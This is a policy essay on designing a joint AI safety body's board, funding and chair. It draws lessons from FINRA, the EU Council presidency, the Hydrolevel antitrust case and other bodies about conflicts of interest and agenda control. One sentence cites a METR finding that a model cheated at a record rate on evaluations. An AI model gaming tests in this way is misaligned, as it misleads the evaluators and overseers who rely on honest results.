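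Stoltmann led an association of lawyers who represent investors, so he had a professional interest in a tougher regulator, but the biographies are easy to check. The method of appointment makes the problem worse. The board appoints its own public governors, so one industry-friendly public member on the nominating committee can help choose others like them. In 2007, the Massachusetts securities regulator suggested letting investor groups pick the public governors instead. An AI body could similarly let scientific academies and consumer groups each appoint a director.

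FINRA's classifications sometimes have consequences. According to FINRA (2025), its chair, Eric Noll, stepped down that year to pursue an opportunity that would have conflicted with his public seat. The board replaced him with Scott Curtis, an executive at the brokerage Raymond James. When member firms first elected Curtis to the board, the trade association FSI (2023) welcomed the result as continuing its "representation" there. This indicates what some firms expect from an industry seat, though not how Curtis votes.

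*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Brad Bennett, a former FINRA enforcement chief, considers the regulator's fines too low and thinks some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay one now and then than to comply. FINRA (2026) says its current reform programme aims to update rules, give firms more support with compliance, and improve protection against fraud and cyberattacks, but it does not list heavier fines as an aim. *FINRA's Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing* (Waddell, 2026) reports that both investor advocates and the industry have criticised the programme.

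The other common complaint is that FINRA seemed reluctant to label brokerages with bad records. Since 2022 it has had a rule for designating them as "restricted", and in June 2023 it gained the power to publish the designation. Nine months later, *Despite Rule Change, Finra's BrokerCheck Tags No Restricted Firms* (Rozen, 2024) found no firm with the label in FINRA's public database. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label.

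FINRA told Rozen that the process was "ongoing". FINRA describes it as an annual exercise that uses numeric thresholds to identify firms that carry much more risk than others of their size. The rule may also have worked before FINRA labelled anyone, since Rozen reports that firms had changed their hiring and dismissed brokers with marks on their records to stay below the threshold. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it did, so a body that declines to use a sanction should probably publish how many cases it considered and why it dropped them.

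This evidence suggests that a public majority on the board is not enough on its own, and that a government overseer may not compensate for its shortcomings. Stoltmann and Edwards cite a 2012 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the SEC had done little or nothing to oversee FINRA's governance. The evidence does not prove, however, that the composition of FINRA's board caused any leniency.

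### The seats an AI body would argue over

Small developers and open-weight developers, which publish their models for anyone to download, may both want a seat on the board. Small developers worry mostly about the cost of compliance, while open-weight developers worry about rules that assume a company can withdraw or monitor its model after release. If they share one seat, one of the two groups will often go unrepresented.

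They also need protection before they join. The SEC found that NASD committees in New York had judged applicants likely to use the disliked small-order system by criteria that the rules did not allow. An AI body's staff should therefore decide on admissions under published criteria, and incumbents should take no part in individual cases.

Cloud and chip companies are harder to classify because they supply the developers and also own stakes in them. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Nvidia has invested in several developers. A seat for Amazon could amount to a second vote for Anthropic. The body could give linked companies a single shared vote, but Google and Anthropic, two of SAFA's three reported founders, would probably not accept that. It may be easier to count cloud and chip companies as industry and keep the whole industry group in a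 minority.

Such a stake could bias Google's vote in either direction. Google gains as an investor if Anthropic's model gets through a review, and as a competitor if the model is held up. An outsider could not tell from the vote which interest had prevailed, or whether either had.

Outside scientists are the most valuable independent directors, and the body needs more than one kind. A machine-learning researcher can judge whether a test was sound, but judging whether a model's answer would help someone make a pathogen takes a virologist. Deployers, meaning the banks, hospitals and software firms that build on the models, know what goes wrong in use. But they represent the public imperfectly, because they also want new models early and cheaply.

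A government observer would attend meetings and read the papers but not vote. Officials who have watched a review are more likely to accept its verdict, though they could informally pressure the board. The stalled federal plan would have had the SEC oversee the new body, according to Bloomberg reporting that Kahn cites. Given the SEC's record with FINRA's governance, an observer would need technical staff and a duty to report publicly on how the board is run.

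One workable board would have 15 voting seats. Frontier developers would hold three, and small developers, open-weight developers and deployers would hold one each. The other nine would go to independent directors, at least five of them scientists. If one independent director sided with the industry, the other independents would still win 8 to 7. Cloud and chip companies could compete for an industry seat but would have none reserved.

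### A test of independence

FINRA's definitions leave gaps that would matter more in AI. Someone who worked for a brokerage counts as part of the industry for only one year after leaving. The by-laws presume that an investor controls a company if they hold at least 20% of its voting stock, but even a 10% stake in a developer worth $500 billion is worth $50 billion, enough to give the holder a strong interest in a verdict. Stoltmann and Edwards point out that the by-laws never define a "material business relationship".

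For an AI body, a "linked company" could mean any member, any company that owns more than 5% of a member, and any company in which a member owns more than 5%. A candidate would fail the test if any of these statements were true:

1. In the past three years, the candidate has worked for a linked company, advised it for pay or sat on its board.
2. The candidate holds shares, options or a right to profits in a linked company, other than through a broadly diversified fund.
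3. More than 5% of the income of the candidate's employer or research group comes from linked companies, counting free computing as income.
4. The candidate's employer needs certification or contracts from the joint body.
5. The candidate's partner or dependent child would fail on either of the first two points.
6. The candidate will not agree to stay out of jobs at linked companies for a year after leaving the board.

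The numbers are judgement calls. The three-year look-back on past employment matches the length of one FINRA term. The rule on shares has no time limit because former employees of private AI companies can hold stock for years after they leave. A researcher who left OpenAI four years ago and kept her shares would meet the rule on past employment but fail the one on shares. The final condition covers people who hope to work for a member later, because that hope could sway a director as much as a past job.

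Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser to SAFA, would fail the test because of his seat at the OpenAI Foundation, which owns part of OpenAI. Beth Barnes, another possible scientific adviser, would fail if METR sought certification from SAFA, however little money it took from the members. Heyman would have failed an equivalent test at FINRA because of his seat at the bank.

A test this strict rules out many of the people who understand frontier models best. They could still advise the board without a vote, or openly take an industry seat. FINRA makes its governors update their classification at least once a year. An AI body could do the same and publish the updates so that journalists and rivals can check them.

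### Who could threaten to withhold money

The SEC traced the market makers' influence over the NASD to their seats on its board and committees, and did not cite withheld dues. FINRA can give a firm that falls behind on its fees 15 days' notice and then suspend it, which is a serious threat to a brokerage that needs its membership to do business. An AI developer could leave a voluntary body much more easily, so how that body raises its money matters more than it does for FINRA.

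Suppose a joint body has five members, carries out 20 reviews a year and has an annual budget of $100 million. It needs at least $70 million a year to run proper reviews. These figures are all invented.

| Member | AI revenue | Reviews a year | Equal dues | Dues by revenue | Fee per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60bn | 4 | $20m | $60m | $20m |
| B | $25bn | 7 | $20m | $25m | $35m |
| C | $10bn | 4 | $20m | $10m | $20m |
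| D | $4bn | 3 | $20m | $4m | $15m |
| E | $1bn | 2 | $20m | $1m | $10m |

With equal dues, no single member can shut the body down by withholding its dues, because $80 million would remain, but any two acting together could. The burden is also uneven, since E pays 2% of its revenue and A pays about 0.03%. Equal dues would keep out many of the small developers that the board is supposed to represent.

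Dues based on revenue are easier on E but give A a veto, because its departure would leave $40 million and the reviews would stop. The reviews could continue if B left, or if C, D and E left together. AI revenue is also hard to measure at a company like Google, which uses AI in search, advertising and cloud services. Computing power used for training might reflect the danger more closely, but developers keep those figures private and would have a reason to understate them. Basing dues on computing power might not remove the veto either, since A's departure would leave $60 million if it had 40% of the computing power.

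With a fee of $5 million per review, B can make the strongest threat because it releases models most often. Without B's fees, the body would have $65 million. Even without a threat, the body loses $15 million if B submits three fewer models. The fee also gives every developer a reason to call a new model a minor update and skip the review.

An endowment would end these threats once the donors had paid it in. At a spending rate of 4% a year, an annual budget of $100 million would require an endowment of $2.5 billion. The donors could still attach conditions at the start, and if the cost of testing doubled, the endowment would cover only half of it. An endowed body that did its job badly would also be harder to correct.

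If dues are based on revenue, capping each member's share shifts costs to the smallest members. With a cap of $25 million, A, B and C would each pay $25 million, D would pay $20 million and E $5 million. No member could close the body alone, but D and E would each pay five times as much as before.

A reserve would be cheaper for them. If A stopped paying its $60 million, the body would need another $30 million a year to stay at its minimum. A $60 million reserve would therefore last two years, probably long enough to find other money and to make A explain itself in public. The body could build the reserve from surpluses. FINRA's board chose to return $100 million of its 2025 fees to member firms (FINRA, 2026), but a younger organisation with fewer and larger payers has more reason to keep its surplus.

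Members of a joint body could withhold computing time as well as money, since some may own the data centres it uses for testing. If a cloud company contributed computing time instead of money, it could slow a review by cutting the body's access. The body would do better to collect dues in money and buy computing time under contract from at least two providers.

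## What can a chair do, and what incentives does the post create?

A board with an independent majority can still end up with the result its chair wants. The chair usually decides what the directors discuss, when they discuss it and whose draft they start from.

The presidency of the Council of the European Union is probably the best-studied chair of a group with competing interests. National ministers negotiate EU laws in the Council, and governments take turns holding the presidency for six months. Häge (2019) points out in *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union* that the EU treaties barely mention the presidency's powers. The presidency gained most of its powers through lower-level rules and habit, because someone had to manage the schedule, prepare compromises and talk to the other EU institutions. The chair of a joint body could gain powers in the same way, even if the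 by-laws grant none.

### How a chair could change a review

A chair who sets the agenda can leave a worrying test result off it, or put it at the end of a long meeting. The chair can also choose which options the directors vote on and in what order.

Control over timing lets a chair hurt a company without opposing its model. If the board meets monthly and the chair decides that a file is not quite ready, the developer loses a month. EU governments tolerate similar control by the Council presidency. The Council's handbook for presidencies requires neutrality but lets each holder set its own political priorities, and Häge argues that this does little harm to the others, since a presidency can delay a matter by six months at most. That may be acceptable for a law that takes years to negotiate, but in a release review the delay itself harms the developer, so a joint body should not be as tolerant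 as the EU.

The chair's choice of reviewers may matter more than any vote. One virologist may worry about every step that a model explains correctly, while another asks only whether a novice could finish the work. A chair who knows their views can predict which verdict each choice would produce.

The chair may also draft the summary, the part busy directors are most likely to read. A summary of METR's finding about GPT-5.6 could open with the model's record rate of cheating or with the warning that the result may not hold in other settings. Both openings would be accurate, but they would leave a director with different impressions. The presidency of the EU Council similarly keeps the single negotiating text, so other governments have to argue against its own compromise.

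A casting vote matters only when the board splits evenly. That could happen on the 15-seat board proposed earlier whenever one director stands aside. If the chair has already voted as a director, breaking the tie amounts to voting twice.

Because the chair speaks for the body, they can influence officials before it reaches a verdict. If the chair called an official halfway through a review to mention "serious concerns", the call might lead to an order like the one that followed Amazon's report on Fable 5. The developer could not recover the weeks it lost, even if the body later cleared its model.

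The chair's early access to confidential submissions is the hardest power to police. A chair employed by a competitor could see a developer's planned launch date and bring forward their own company's release, and the review's records would contain no evidence of it. The government holding the EU presidency gains a similar advantage from "confessionals", private meetings in which each of the other governments tells it what they could accept.

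### How the order of votes can decide the result

Suppose three directors must choose between a full release, a limited release to vetted customers, and a hold for two more months of testing. The first, from a large developer, wants a full release. The second, a scientist, wants a limited release first in order to learn from it. The third, a startup founder, prefers the hold and ranks the limited release last because it would give a few favoured customers a head start.

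| Director | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Full release | Limited release | Hold |
| Scientist | Limited release | Hold | Full release |
| Startup founder | Hold | Full release | Limited release |

Full release beats limited release, limited release beats a hold, and a hold beats full release, each by two votes to one. If the board votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the chair can get any result by choosing which option to keep for last.

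| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited release or hold | Limited release | Limited or full release | Full release |
| Full release or hold | Hold | Hold or limited release | Limited release |
| Full or limited release | Full release | Full release or hold | Hold |

The directors might anticipate this. Under the first order, the scientist can see that limited release will lose to full release in the second vote, so she does better to vote for a hold in the first. The hold then wins both votes. But a chair who wants a full release and expects the directors to think ahead can switch to the second order. The founder then sees that a hold would lose to limited release, his last choice, so he votes for full release in the first round, and full release wins. The chair needs to know how the directors rank the options and how far ahead they think, which is one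 reason private conversations with them are valuable.

The trick works only if the preferences run in a circle. If the scientist preferred full release to a hold, full release would beat both alternatives and win under every order. The chair could then stop it only by keeping it off the ballot. It is hard to say how often real reviews would produce a circle, but the by-laws can easily remove the temptation by fixing the order of votes in advance. A fixed order may still favour one type of verdict, but the chair cannot adjust it to suit a particular company.

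### What a chair employed by a member stands to gain

A chair who works for a member company has some reason to delay that company's rivals. Suppose, using invented figures, that delaying a competitor by a month is worth $30 million to the chair's employer, and that exposure would cost it $200 million in lost business and trust. On money alone, the delay pays if the chance of exposure is below 15%. The temptation is strongest when the two companies have similar models close to release and the chair can pass off the delay as routine scheduling. If the secretariat has to publish the date of every submission and the reason for every postponement, exposure becomes more likely and the delay may no longer pay.

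There is some evidence that chairs with a conflict of interest prefer delay to open argument. When the British government took over the presidency in 1992, it had serious reservations about an EU directive on working time. It stalled the negotiations and made little attempt to rewrite the law in its favour, according to research by the political scientist Mareike Kleine that Häge summarises. Kleine argues that other governments trust a presidency's recommendation only when the presidency has nothing to gain from it. Britain would have met resistance if it had argued for its own position, and stalling was easier.

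In the weeks before the chair's own company launches a model, the chair's strongest incentive is probably to ease it through review, especially if a competitor has just released a better one. Recusal, or standing aside from the review, addresses the obvious conflict of interest. But the chair can also help the company by pushing for a lenient standard months earlier, when no model is formally under review and nobody thinks to ask for a recusal.

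Prestige creates a different incentive. Some scholars of the EU think the presidency burdens its holder, because others judge the holder by how many agreements it produces, and it gives up its own interests to get them. A chair of a joint body might similarly want to announce prompt, unanimous verdicts. This motive is likely to dominate when neither the chair's employer nor a close competitor has much at stake. It is mostly useful because it gets work done, but it could lead a chair to rush a scientist who wants another week.

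The chair also has reason to want to be seen as fair. If the body clears a model that then causes a disaster, or blocks one for reasons that turn out to be bogus, journalists will look first at the chair. This incentive should be strongest for a chair who has a reputation outside the company and whose actions outsiders can trace. It is much weaker if the chair's salary, shares and next promotion all depend on the employer, or if nobody is likely to discover the chair's interference.

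### The Hydrolevel case

A chair with a conflict of interest can do serious harm with one letter, as the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) learned in the 1970s. ASME was a nonprofit with over 90,000 members and more than 400 codes and standards. The codes were advisory, but 46 US states had adopted its boiler code. The facts that follow come from the US Supreme Court's decision in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982).

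A boiler can overheat or explode if its water runs low, so the code required a device that shuts off the fuel. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In the mid-1960s, a smaller company, Hydrolevel, began selling one with a short time delay, so it didn't cut the fuel every time the water bubbled. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won over Brooklyn Union Gas, an important M&M customer.

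John James, a vice president of M&M, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and other M&M officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler. James and Hardin helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. Another M&M vice president signed it.

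As usual, ASME's staff secretary passed the letter to the chairman of the relevant subcommittee, Hardin. He was therefore answering a question he had helped to write. By treating his reply as an "unofficial communication", he avoided showing it to the full subcommittee. The secretary signed it without checking its accuracy and sent it on ASME's stationery on April 29, 1971.

The reply warned that with a time delay, the water might fall to a dangerous level. The warning was bad engineering, because a device placed high enough in the boiler would cut off the fuel in time even with a delay. M&M instructed its salesmen to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

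Hydrolevel learned of the reply several months later from a former customer, and in March 1972 it demanded a correction. By then James had become the subcommittee's chairman. The subcommittee voted to confirm part of the original reply, and James reported the recommendation to the main committee. In June, the committee wrote to Hydrolevel that the code did not prohibit time delays, but the letter also "confirmed the intent" of the original reply and included a warning that James had suggested, and customers remained wary.

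ASME investigated after the *Wall Street Journal* reported the affair in 1974. It concluded that all its officials had acted properly, and it never discovered James's part in the original letter. His part became known only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 1975. Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold everything it owned for salvage value, except the lawsuit.

M&M settled for $725,000 and Hartford for $75,000. ASME went to trial and lost. The initial judgment was more than $7 million, but an appeals court found the damages excessive and ordered a new calculation. In 1982 the Supreme Court upheld ASME's liability by six votes to three. Five of the six justices reasoned that an organisation is liable when its officers break competition law with "apparent authority", meaning that outsiders reasonably believe the officers speak for it. They considered ASME liable even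 though it had gained nothing from the scheme. They argued that if ASME were liable only for acts it had approved, it would have an incentive to know as little as possible about what its officers were doing.

The dissenting justices thought this unfair to a nonprofit that had no realistic way of protecting itself. ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and might respond to the ruling by refusing to answer any. The majority pointed out that ASME had already found a way to protect itself by publishing its written interpretations, which it began doing after the affair. It also scrutinized them more closely, and found and corrected some technical errors. The Court noted that the case did not involve a good-faith interpretation reasonably supported by health or safety considerations, so the ruling does not make every negative verdict on a rival's product illegal.

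One document suggests M&M valued James's position for more than prestige. In November 1973, an M&M executive recommended keeping him because of his "efforts and skill in influencing the various code making bodies". The executive described this influence as a planned strategy and said it had helped M&M win more than 70% of the market. Frontier developers may have no such plans, but a company that pays an employee to chair a standards body will ask what it gets in return.

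Experts with commercial ties are not always a problem. ASCE's *Standards and anti competitive behavior the hydrolevel case* (2011), an ethics column from a society of civil engineers, defends their participation when a committee balances its members' interests and everyone discloses them. But disclosing employers would not have been enough at ASME, because Hardin did not work for M&M, and ITT, the conglomerate that controlled Hartford, did not acquire M&M until later that year.

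### Does the EU presidency get its way?

Hydrolevel is an extreme case. The research on the EU Council is more useful for judging what an ordinary chair does under ordinary scrutiny.

Jonas Tallberg, whose work Häge reviews, used case studies to show that presidencies can put new issues on the Council's agenda and keep others off it. Finland, for example, used its presidency to promote a "northern dimension" in the EU's foreign relations. Häge compared six decisions and found that presidencies schedule more meetings on the files they care about and involve ministers earlier. Researchers can use case studies like these to learn how a chair exerts influence, but not to estimate the average size of the effect.

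Two statistical studies used the same data set on 66 legislative proposals from around 1999 and 2000. For each disputed issue, experts had placed every government's position and the final outcome on a scale from 0 to 100. Thomson, in *The council presidency in the European Union*, compared the distances between positions and outcomes and found that outcomes were more favourable to the government that held the chair when the Council adopted the law. Warntjen (2008), in *The Council Presidency*, found this result to be significant at the 10% level, which is fairly weak evidence.

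Warntjen also objected to comparing distances across issues. In two disputes over the same education programme, 100 points stood for the gap between no funding and €2.5 billion in one and the difference between two phrases in the other. He therefore simply asked whether a government did better on each issue than a model of the negotiations predicted.

He used two models because nobody knows quite how the Council bargains. The compromise model assumes that governments meet somewhere in the middle. It predicts the average position, with more weight for governments that have more voting power and care more about the issue:

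predicted outcome = Σ(*s* × *v* × *p*) / Σ(*s* × *v*)

In this formula, *s* is how much a government cares, *v* is its voting power and *p* is its position. Suppose two governments have equal power, but the one at 20 cares twice as much as the one at 80. The model predicts (2 × 20 + 80) / 3 = 40. If the actual outcome is 55, the government at 80 did better than the model predicted. The other model assumes hard bargaining, in which the government whose vote is just enough to pass a law can insist on its own position.

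Warntjen analysed 94 issues and 1,381 government positions. He controlled for support from the European Commission in all his regressions, and for the voting threshold and type of law in most of them. Under the hard-bargaining model, an ordinary government without the Commission's support had a 14.5% chance of doing better than predicted. Holding the presidency at the final stage raised that by 16.3 percentage points, to about 31%. Under the compromise model, holding it at the final stage roughly doubled a government's odds of beating the prediction. Holding it at earlier stages made no reliable difference once he added the controls.

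The effect is large, but the evidence has limits. Only one government can hold the presidency when an issue is settled, so the estimate rests on at most 94 cases. The measure records whether a government beat the prediction, not by how much. Presidencies may also finish the deals they like and leave the others to their successors. They would then appear to shift outcomes when they had mainly chosen when to stop negotiating. Control over timing would still be a form of influence, and a worrying one for a body that reviews releases.

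Later voting data give a more mixed picture. Since the late 2000s, presidencies have worked in groups of three that share a programme. *Voting Behavior in the Council of the European Union*, by van Gruisen, Vangerven and Crombez, analysed 1,038 laws from 2007 to 2014 and found that governments voted in favour more often while they belonged to such a group. Holding the presidency itself had no significant additional effect. A vote in favour is only a rough sign that a government got what it wanted, since it may also support a law because it helped to organise the talks.

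A joint body could be better or worse than the Council at restraining its chair. The Commission and Parliament know the Council's files well and can expose a misleading presidency. A private AI body might have no equivalent, and its directors might be unable to check technical claims for themselves. On the other hand, EU governments openly use the presidency to pursue their own priorities, which a joint body could forbid its chair to do.

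### Member, independent director or chief executive?

A chair from a member company brings the same inside knowledge as the company directors, and other companies may cooperate more readily with someone who has run the same kind of laboratory. Such a chair is good enough for a body that only circulates incident reports or publishes shared practice. For release reviews the conflicts are too frequent, because in nearly every case the chair's employer is either the company under review or one of its competitors. Rotating the post among members would spread the employer's advantage without removing it.

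An independent chair has no product to protect but, like other independent directors, relies on insiders for technical advice. An independent chair may also be too cautious, because the public will remember a chair who cleared a model that caused a disaster, while the benefits lost by wrongly blocking a model are harder to see.

A chief executive who also chairs the board would know the cases best and could act quickly. But the board is supposed to supervise the chief executive. If the body's staff missed a dangerous capability, the chief executive, who is responsible for their work, would decide whether the directors discussed it. A chief executive may also want a larger staff and budget, and so favour tests that require them.

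SAFA's founders seem to be leaning towards separating the posts of chair and chief executive, as FINRA does, and appointing outsiders to both. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which relays The Information's reporting, they considered Krishnan and Prabhakar for chief executive and Rice and Friedberg for chair. None of the four is known for technical work on frontier models, so whoever becomes chair would need strong scientific directors.

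An independent chair and a separate chief executive look like the best choice for a body that reviews releases. The independent chair's lack of expertise is a real drawback, but other directors and staff can supply expertise more easily than they can counteract a chair's conflict of interest.

### Safeguards

The first safeguard is a narrow written mandate that leaves the chair to run meetings and gives most of the other powers to someone else. One possible division is:

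| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Order of reviews | The secretariat, by date of complete submission |
| Order of votes | Fixed in the by-laws |
| Choice of reviewers | The secretariat, by lot from qualified people without conflicts |
| Summary of the evidence | The reviewers, with any dissent attached |
| Ties | A fixed rule, with no casting vote for the chair |
| Statements to press and government | The chair, using text the board has approved |
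| Confidential submissions | The reviewers and a few staff; the chair sees only what the other directors see |

The one exception should be that if staff find an immediate danger, the chief executive can warn the government at once, with a written copy to the board and the developer. Waiting for a board meeting would be reckless, and the written copy makes it harder to disguise a commercial attack as an emergency.

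Recusal should cover everything a conflicted chair does in a case, including scheduling, phone calls and comments on drafts. A chair from a member company would have to stand aside from cases involving that company's models or their direct competitors. On a body with three large members, that might leave the chair very few cases.

An independent director should take over from the chair for individual release reviews. Handing over to a deputy from another company is a common remedy for a chair's conflict of interest, but in these reviews it can make matters worse. If a chair from OpenAI stands aside when the body reviews an OpenAI model and a deputy from Anthropic takes over, the new chair's company gains if that model is late. Having different employers also didn't stop James and Hardin from acting together as vice chairman and chairman of the same subcommittee. A deputy from another firm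 can still usefully watch the chair in general business, such as budgets and research.

The secretariat needs real authority for any of this to work. ASME's secretary only forwarded the inquiry to the chairman and signed whatever reply came back. In a joint body, the staff member who assigns reviewers should also ask who helped prepare each complaint or submission. A second technically qualified person should check any ruling before it goes out in the body's name. The body should publish the ruling, with trade secrets removed, so that the affected company does not learn of it from a customer it has lost.

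## Should the chair rotate, and how long should a term last?

No AI developer appears to have publicly proposed that the companies take turns chairing a shared safety body. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared recent statements by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found "a variety of proposals without clear rules". SAFA's founders seem to prefer outsiders for both chair and chief executive.

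Elon Musk's proposal for peer review among rivals comes closest to shared control. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, reports that Musk wants the leading companies to hold a call every few weeks and to give competitors a week or two of early access to new models. The government would act only if a company flagged a security problem that it was not working to address. The proposal does not include a chair, but someone would have to convene the calls, and the companies could easily take turns doing so. Rotating who runs release reviews is much harder to justify, and the case for it has to rest on evidence from other fields.

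### What rotation could and could not do

A rotating chair passes among the members in a fixed order after a fixed term. Its main advantage is that no company keeps the post permanently. If a Google employee chaired SAFA indefinitely, Aidan Gomez's complaint about a "cartel", reported by The Straits Times, would be easier to believe. Rotation would only partly answer that complaint, because if the chair passed from Google to OpenAI to Anthropic, companies like Gomez's would still have no part in writing the rules.

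Rotation also means that each chair's company will later be reviewed under a chair from a company it once judged. This gives the current chair a reason to be fair, though it can equally be a reason to be lenient. A clearer benefit is that every company learns how reviews work. After a full cycle, each member company employs someone who has seen why submissions stall and what reviewers need. Its next submission should be better as a result, and the company will find it harder to dismiss the process as a rival's invention.

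The most obvious drawback of rotation is the loss of continuity. A new chair has to learn the procedures, the people and the history of open disputes, and may leave soon after learning them. Companies may also be reluctant to give up one of their best people for a temporary post. A junior or distracted chair will depend on the secretariat. That may be an improvement if the staff are good, but the board will then be supervising someone other than the person it thinks it put in charge.

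A rotating chair will also eventually go to a member that is fighting with another member or wants the body to fail. Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman have been arguing in court and on social media. Musk told *The Economist* that they could "set aside our personal differences", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, and perhaps they could. But a rotation that included both their companies would at some point put one in charge while the other had a model under review. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. A chair from a company with that view could let a year pass with little done, without breaking any rule.

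### When a wronged rival gets its turn

Suppose five companies, A to E, each hold the chair for one year in alphabetical order. A holds it now and unfairly delays a rival's model. The rival can retaliate in a year if it is B, but has to wait four years if it is E.

Let *L* be A's loss when the retaliation comes. Companies care less about distant losses, so suppose that A treats a dollar lost next year as 70 cents lost today. The yearly discount factor is then 0.7, and a loss of *L* in *k* years is equivalent to losing 0.7^*k* × *L* now. If terms last six months instead of a year, each wait for retaliation is half as long.

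| Wronged rival | Value today with one-year terms | Value today with six-month terms |
|---|---|---|
| B, next in line | 0.70*L* | 0.84*L* |
| C | 0.49*L* | 0.70*L* |
| D | 0.34*L* | 0.59*L* |
| E, last in line | 0.24*L* | 0.49*L* |

In the earlier example of a conflicted chair, delaying a competitor for a month was worth $30 million to A. If retaliation would cost A $60 million, the threat of it from B is worth $42 million today under one-year terms, so A does better to leave B alone. The threat from C is worth only $29.4 million and the threat from E $14.4 million. On money alone, and ignoring the risk of exposure, A can therefore profitably delay three of its four rivals, C, D and E. Six-month terms would protect B, C and D, but the threat from E would still be worth slightly less than $30 million.

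The assumed discount factor of 0.7 may be too high. A also has to believe that the body will still exist when the rival's turn comes. If the companies see a 20% chance each year that a federal agency will replace it, the discount factor falls to 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. With one-year terms, retaliation is then worth 0.56*L* from B and 0.10*L* from E. Replacement is a real possibility for SAFA, since one of its founders is campaigning for such an agency.

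Shorter terms may help less than the table suggests, because a six-month chair also has less time to retaliate. If this halves the loss, the six-month values run from 0.42*L* to 0.25*L*, which is weaker than a one-year term for B and about the same for E. But even a six-month chair has time to hold up one important model for a month, so a short term might not reduce the loss at all for a company with a model in the queue.

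This deterrent depends on retaliation that is itself an abuse, because B would punish A by holding back a model that may be safe. The safeguards proposed earlier, such as a queue ordered by date and reviewers chosen by lot, would stop A from delaying its rivals, but they would also stop B from retaliating. Rotation therefore adds little deterrence unless a body's safeguards are weak enough to let its chairs retaliate.

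A better form of the same idea is to have the next chair inspect the previous chair's records. If B takes over and finds that A postponed a review without recording a reason, B can report this to the board without harming anyone's model. This works only if the records are complete and A cannot edit them before leaving.

### How successive chairs could trade leniency

A chair that has reason to fear retaliation can, by the same calculation, have reason to trade favours. Suppose A could clear B's model early despite a weak test result. This would be worth $50 million to B and cost A $20 million, mainly because some customers would switch to B's product. If A expects B to return the favour, that return is worth 0.7 × $50 million = $35 million to A today, so A gains $15 million by clearing the model.

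With one-year terms, a return favour from C is worth $24.5 million, so A also gains by being lenient to C. Favours from D and E are worth $17.2 million and $12 million, which is less than they cost. With six-month terms, the four favours are worth $41.8 million, $35 million, $29.3 million and $24.5 million, so A gains by being lenient to all four rivals. In these examples, halving the term increases the number of rivals A is afraid to delay, from one to three, but it also increases the number A would like to favour, from two to four.

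This can happen without anyone proposing a deal. A chair can avoid making trouble and expect the next chair to do the same. The companies may never think of it as a trade, just as market makers on Nasdaq followed their pricing convention without an express agreement.

Leniency is also harder to catch than obstruction, because a company that got an easy review has every reason to keep quiet, while one whose model is stuck will complain. The other competitors lose when B's model gets through early, and they might object if they could see the evidence. They are less likely to object if they expect the same treatment for their own models. The public bears much of the risk of a wrongful clearance but doesn't get a turn as chair.

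### Why rotation does not replace recusal

If each of the five companies submits three models a year, a chair serving a one-year term oversees 15 reviews: three of models from the chair's own company and 12 of models from its rivals. A full five-year cycle includes 75 reviews, and the chair has a conflict of interest in every one.

Rotating the chair would spread these conflicts evenly among the companies, which is fairer, but a chair from any member company would still have to stand aside from almost every review.

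A published rota also lets companies time their submissions to suit the chair. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in July 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had all released new models within the previous month. Companies that release models this often can release one a few weeks earlier or later. If they know that a friendly chair will hand over to a hostile one on January 1, the body should expect a rush of submissions in December. The body could remove most of this incentive by keeping the chair out of individual reviews, which would make the choice of chair much less important.

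### Rotation at a technology industry body

The nearest precedent among technology companies is the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017. Its members share digital fingerprints of known terrorist images and videos so that each can find copies on its own service. The chair of its operating board rotates among companies, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, began a one-year term in January 2023. A separate executive director runs the organisation, so the daily work does not depend on which company holds the chair.

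Disputes over GIFCT have been more about who can join than about who chairs it. WIRED reported in 2024 on conflicts inside the group, including TikTok's unsuccessful attempt to join. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argued in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020) that this kind of cooperation can let a few large platforms set rules for online speech with little accountability. Rotating the chair among member companies does nothing for a company they keep out, and it can make the body look more open than it is.

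GIFCT is a good model for sharing incident reports because its own work is similar. It is a much weaker model for release reviews. Its chair does not decide whether a competitor may launch a product, so a member has little to gain from misusing the post. Even if the chair changes hands smoothly at GIFCT, it might not at a body with more power.

### The Kimberley Process

The member governments of the Kimberley Process, which began certifying rough diamonds in 2003, try to keep diamonds that finance rebel groups out of legal trade. One government holds the chair for a year, and the vice-chair normally succeeds it. In principle, each new chair has therefore already spent a year observing how another government does the job.

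This has not always happened. The United Arab Emirates chaired the process in both 2024 and 2025. The Indian government announced in December 2025 that India would become vice-chair on December 25 and chair on January 1, which gave it about a week as vice-chair to prepare. A succession rule preserves continuity only if the members agree on a successor in time.

The process has also had a chair who went further than other members would accept. In 2011 the process was restricting exports from the Marange diamond fields in Zimbabwe, where soldiers had killed miners. That March, the chair, an official from the Democratic Republic of Congo, announced that exports from some of the mines could go ahead. The United States, the European Union and Canada objected that the members had not reached the consensus that the rules required. For months, traders had to decide whether to believe the chair or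 the objectors. The members reached a compromise in November, and in December the campaign group Global Witness, which had helped create the process, left it.

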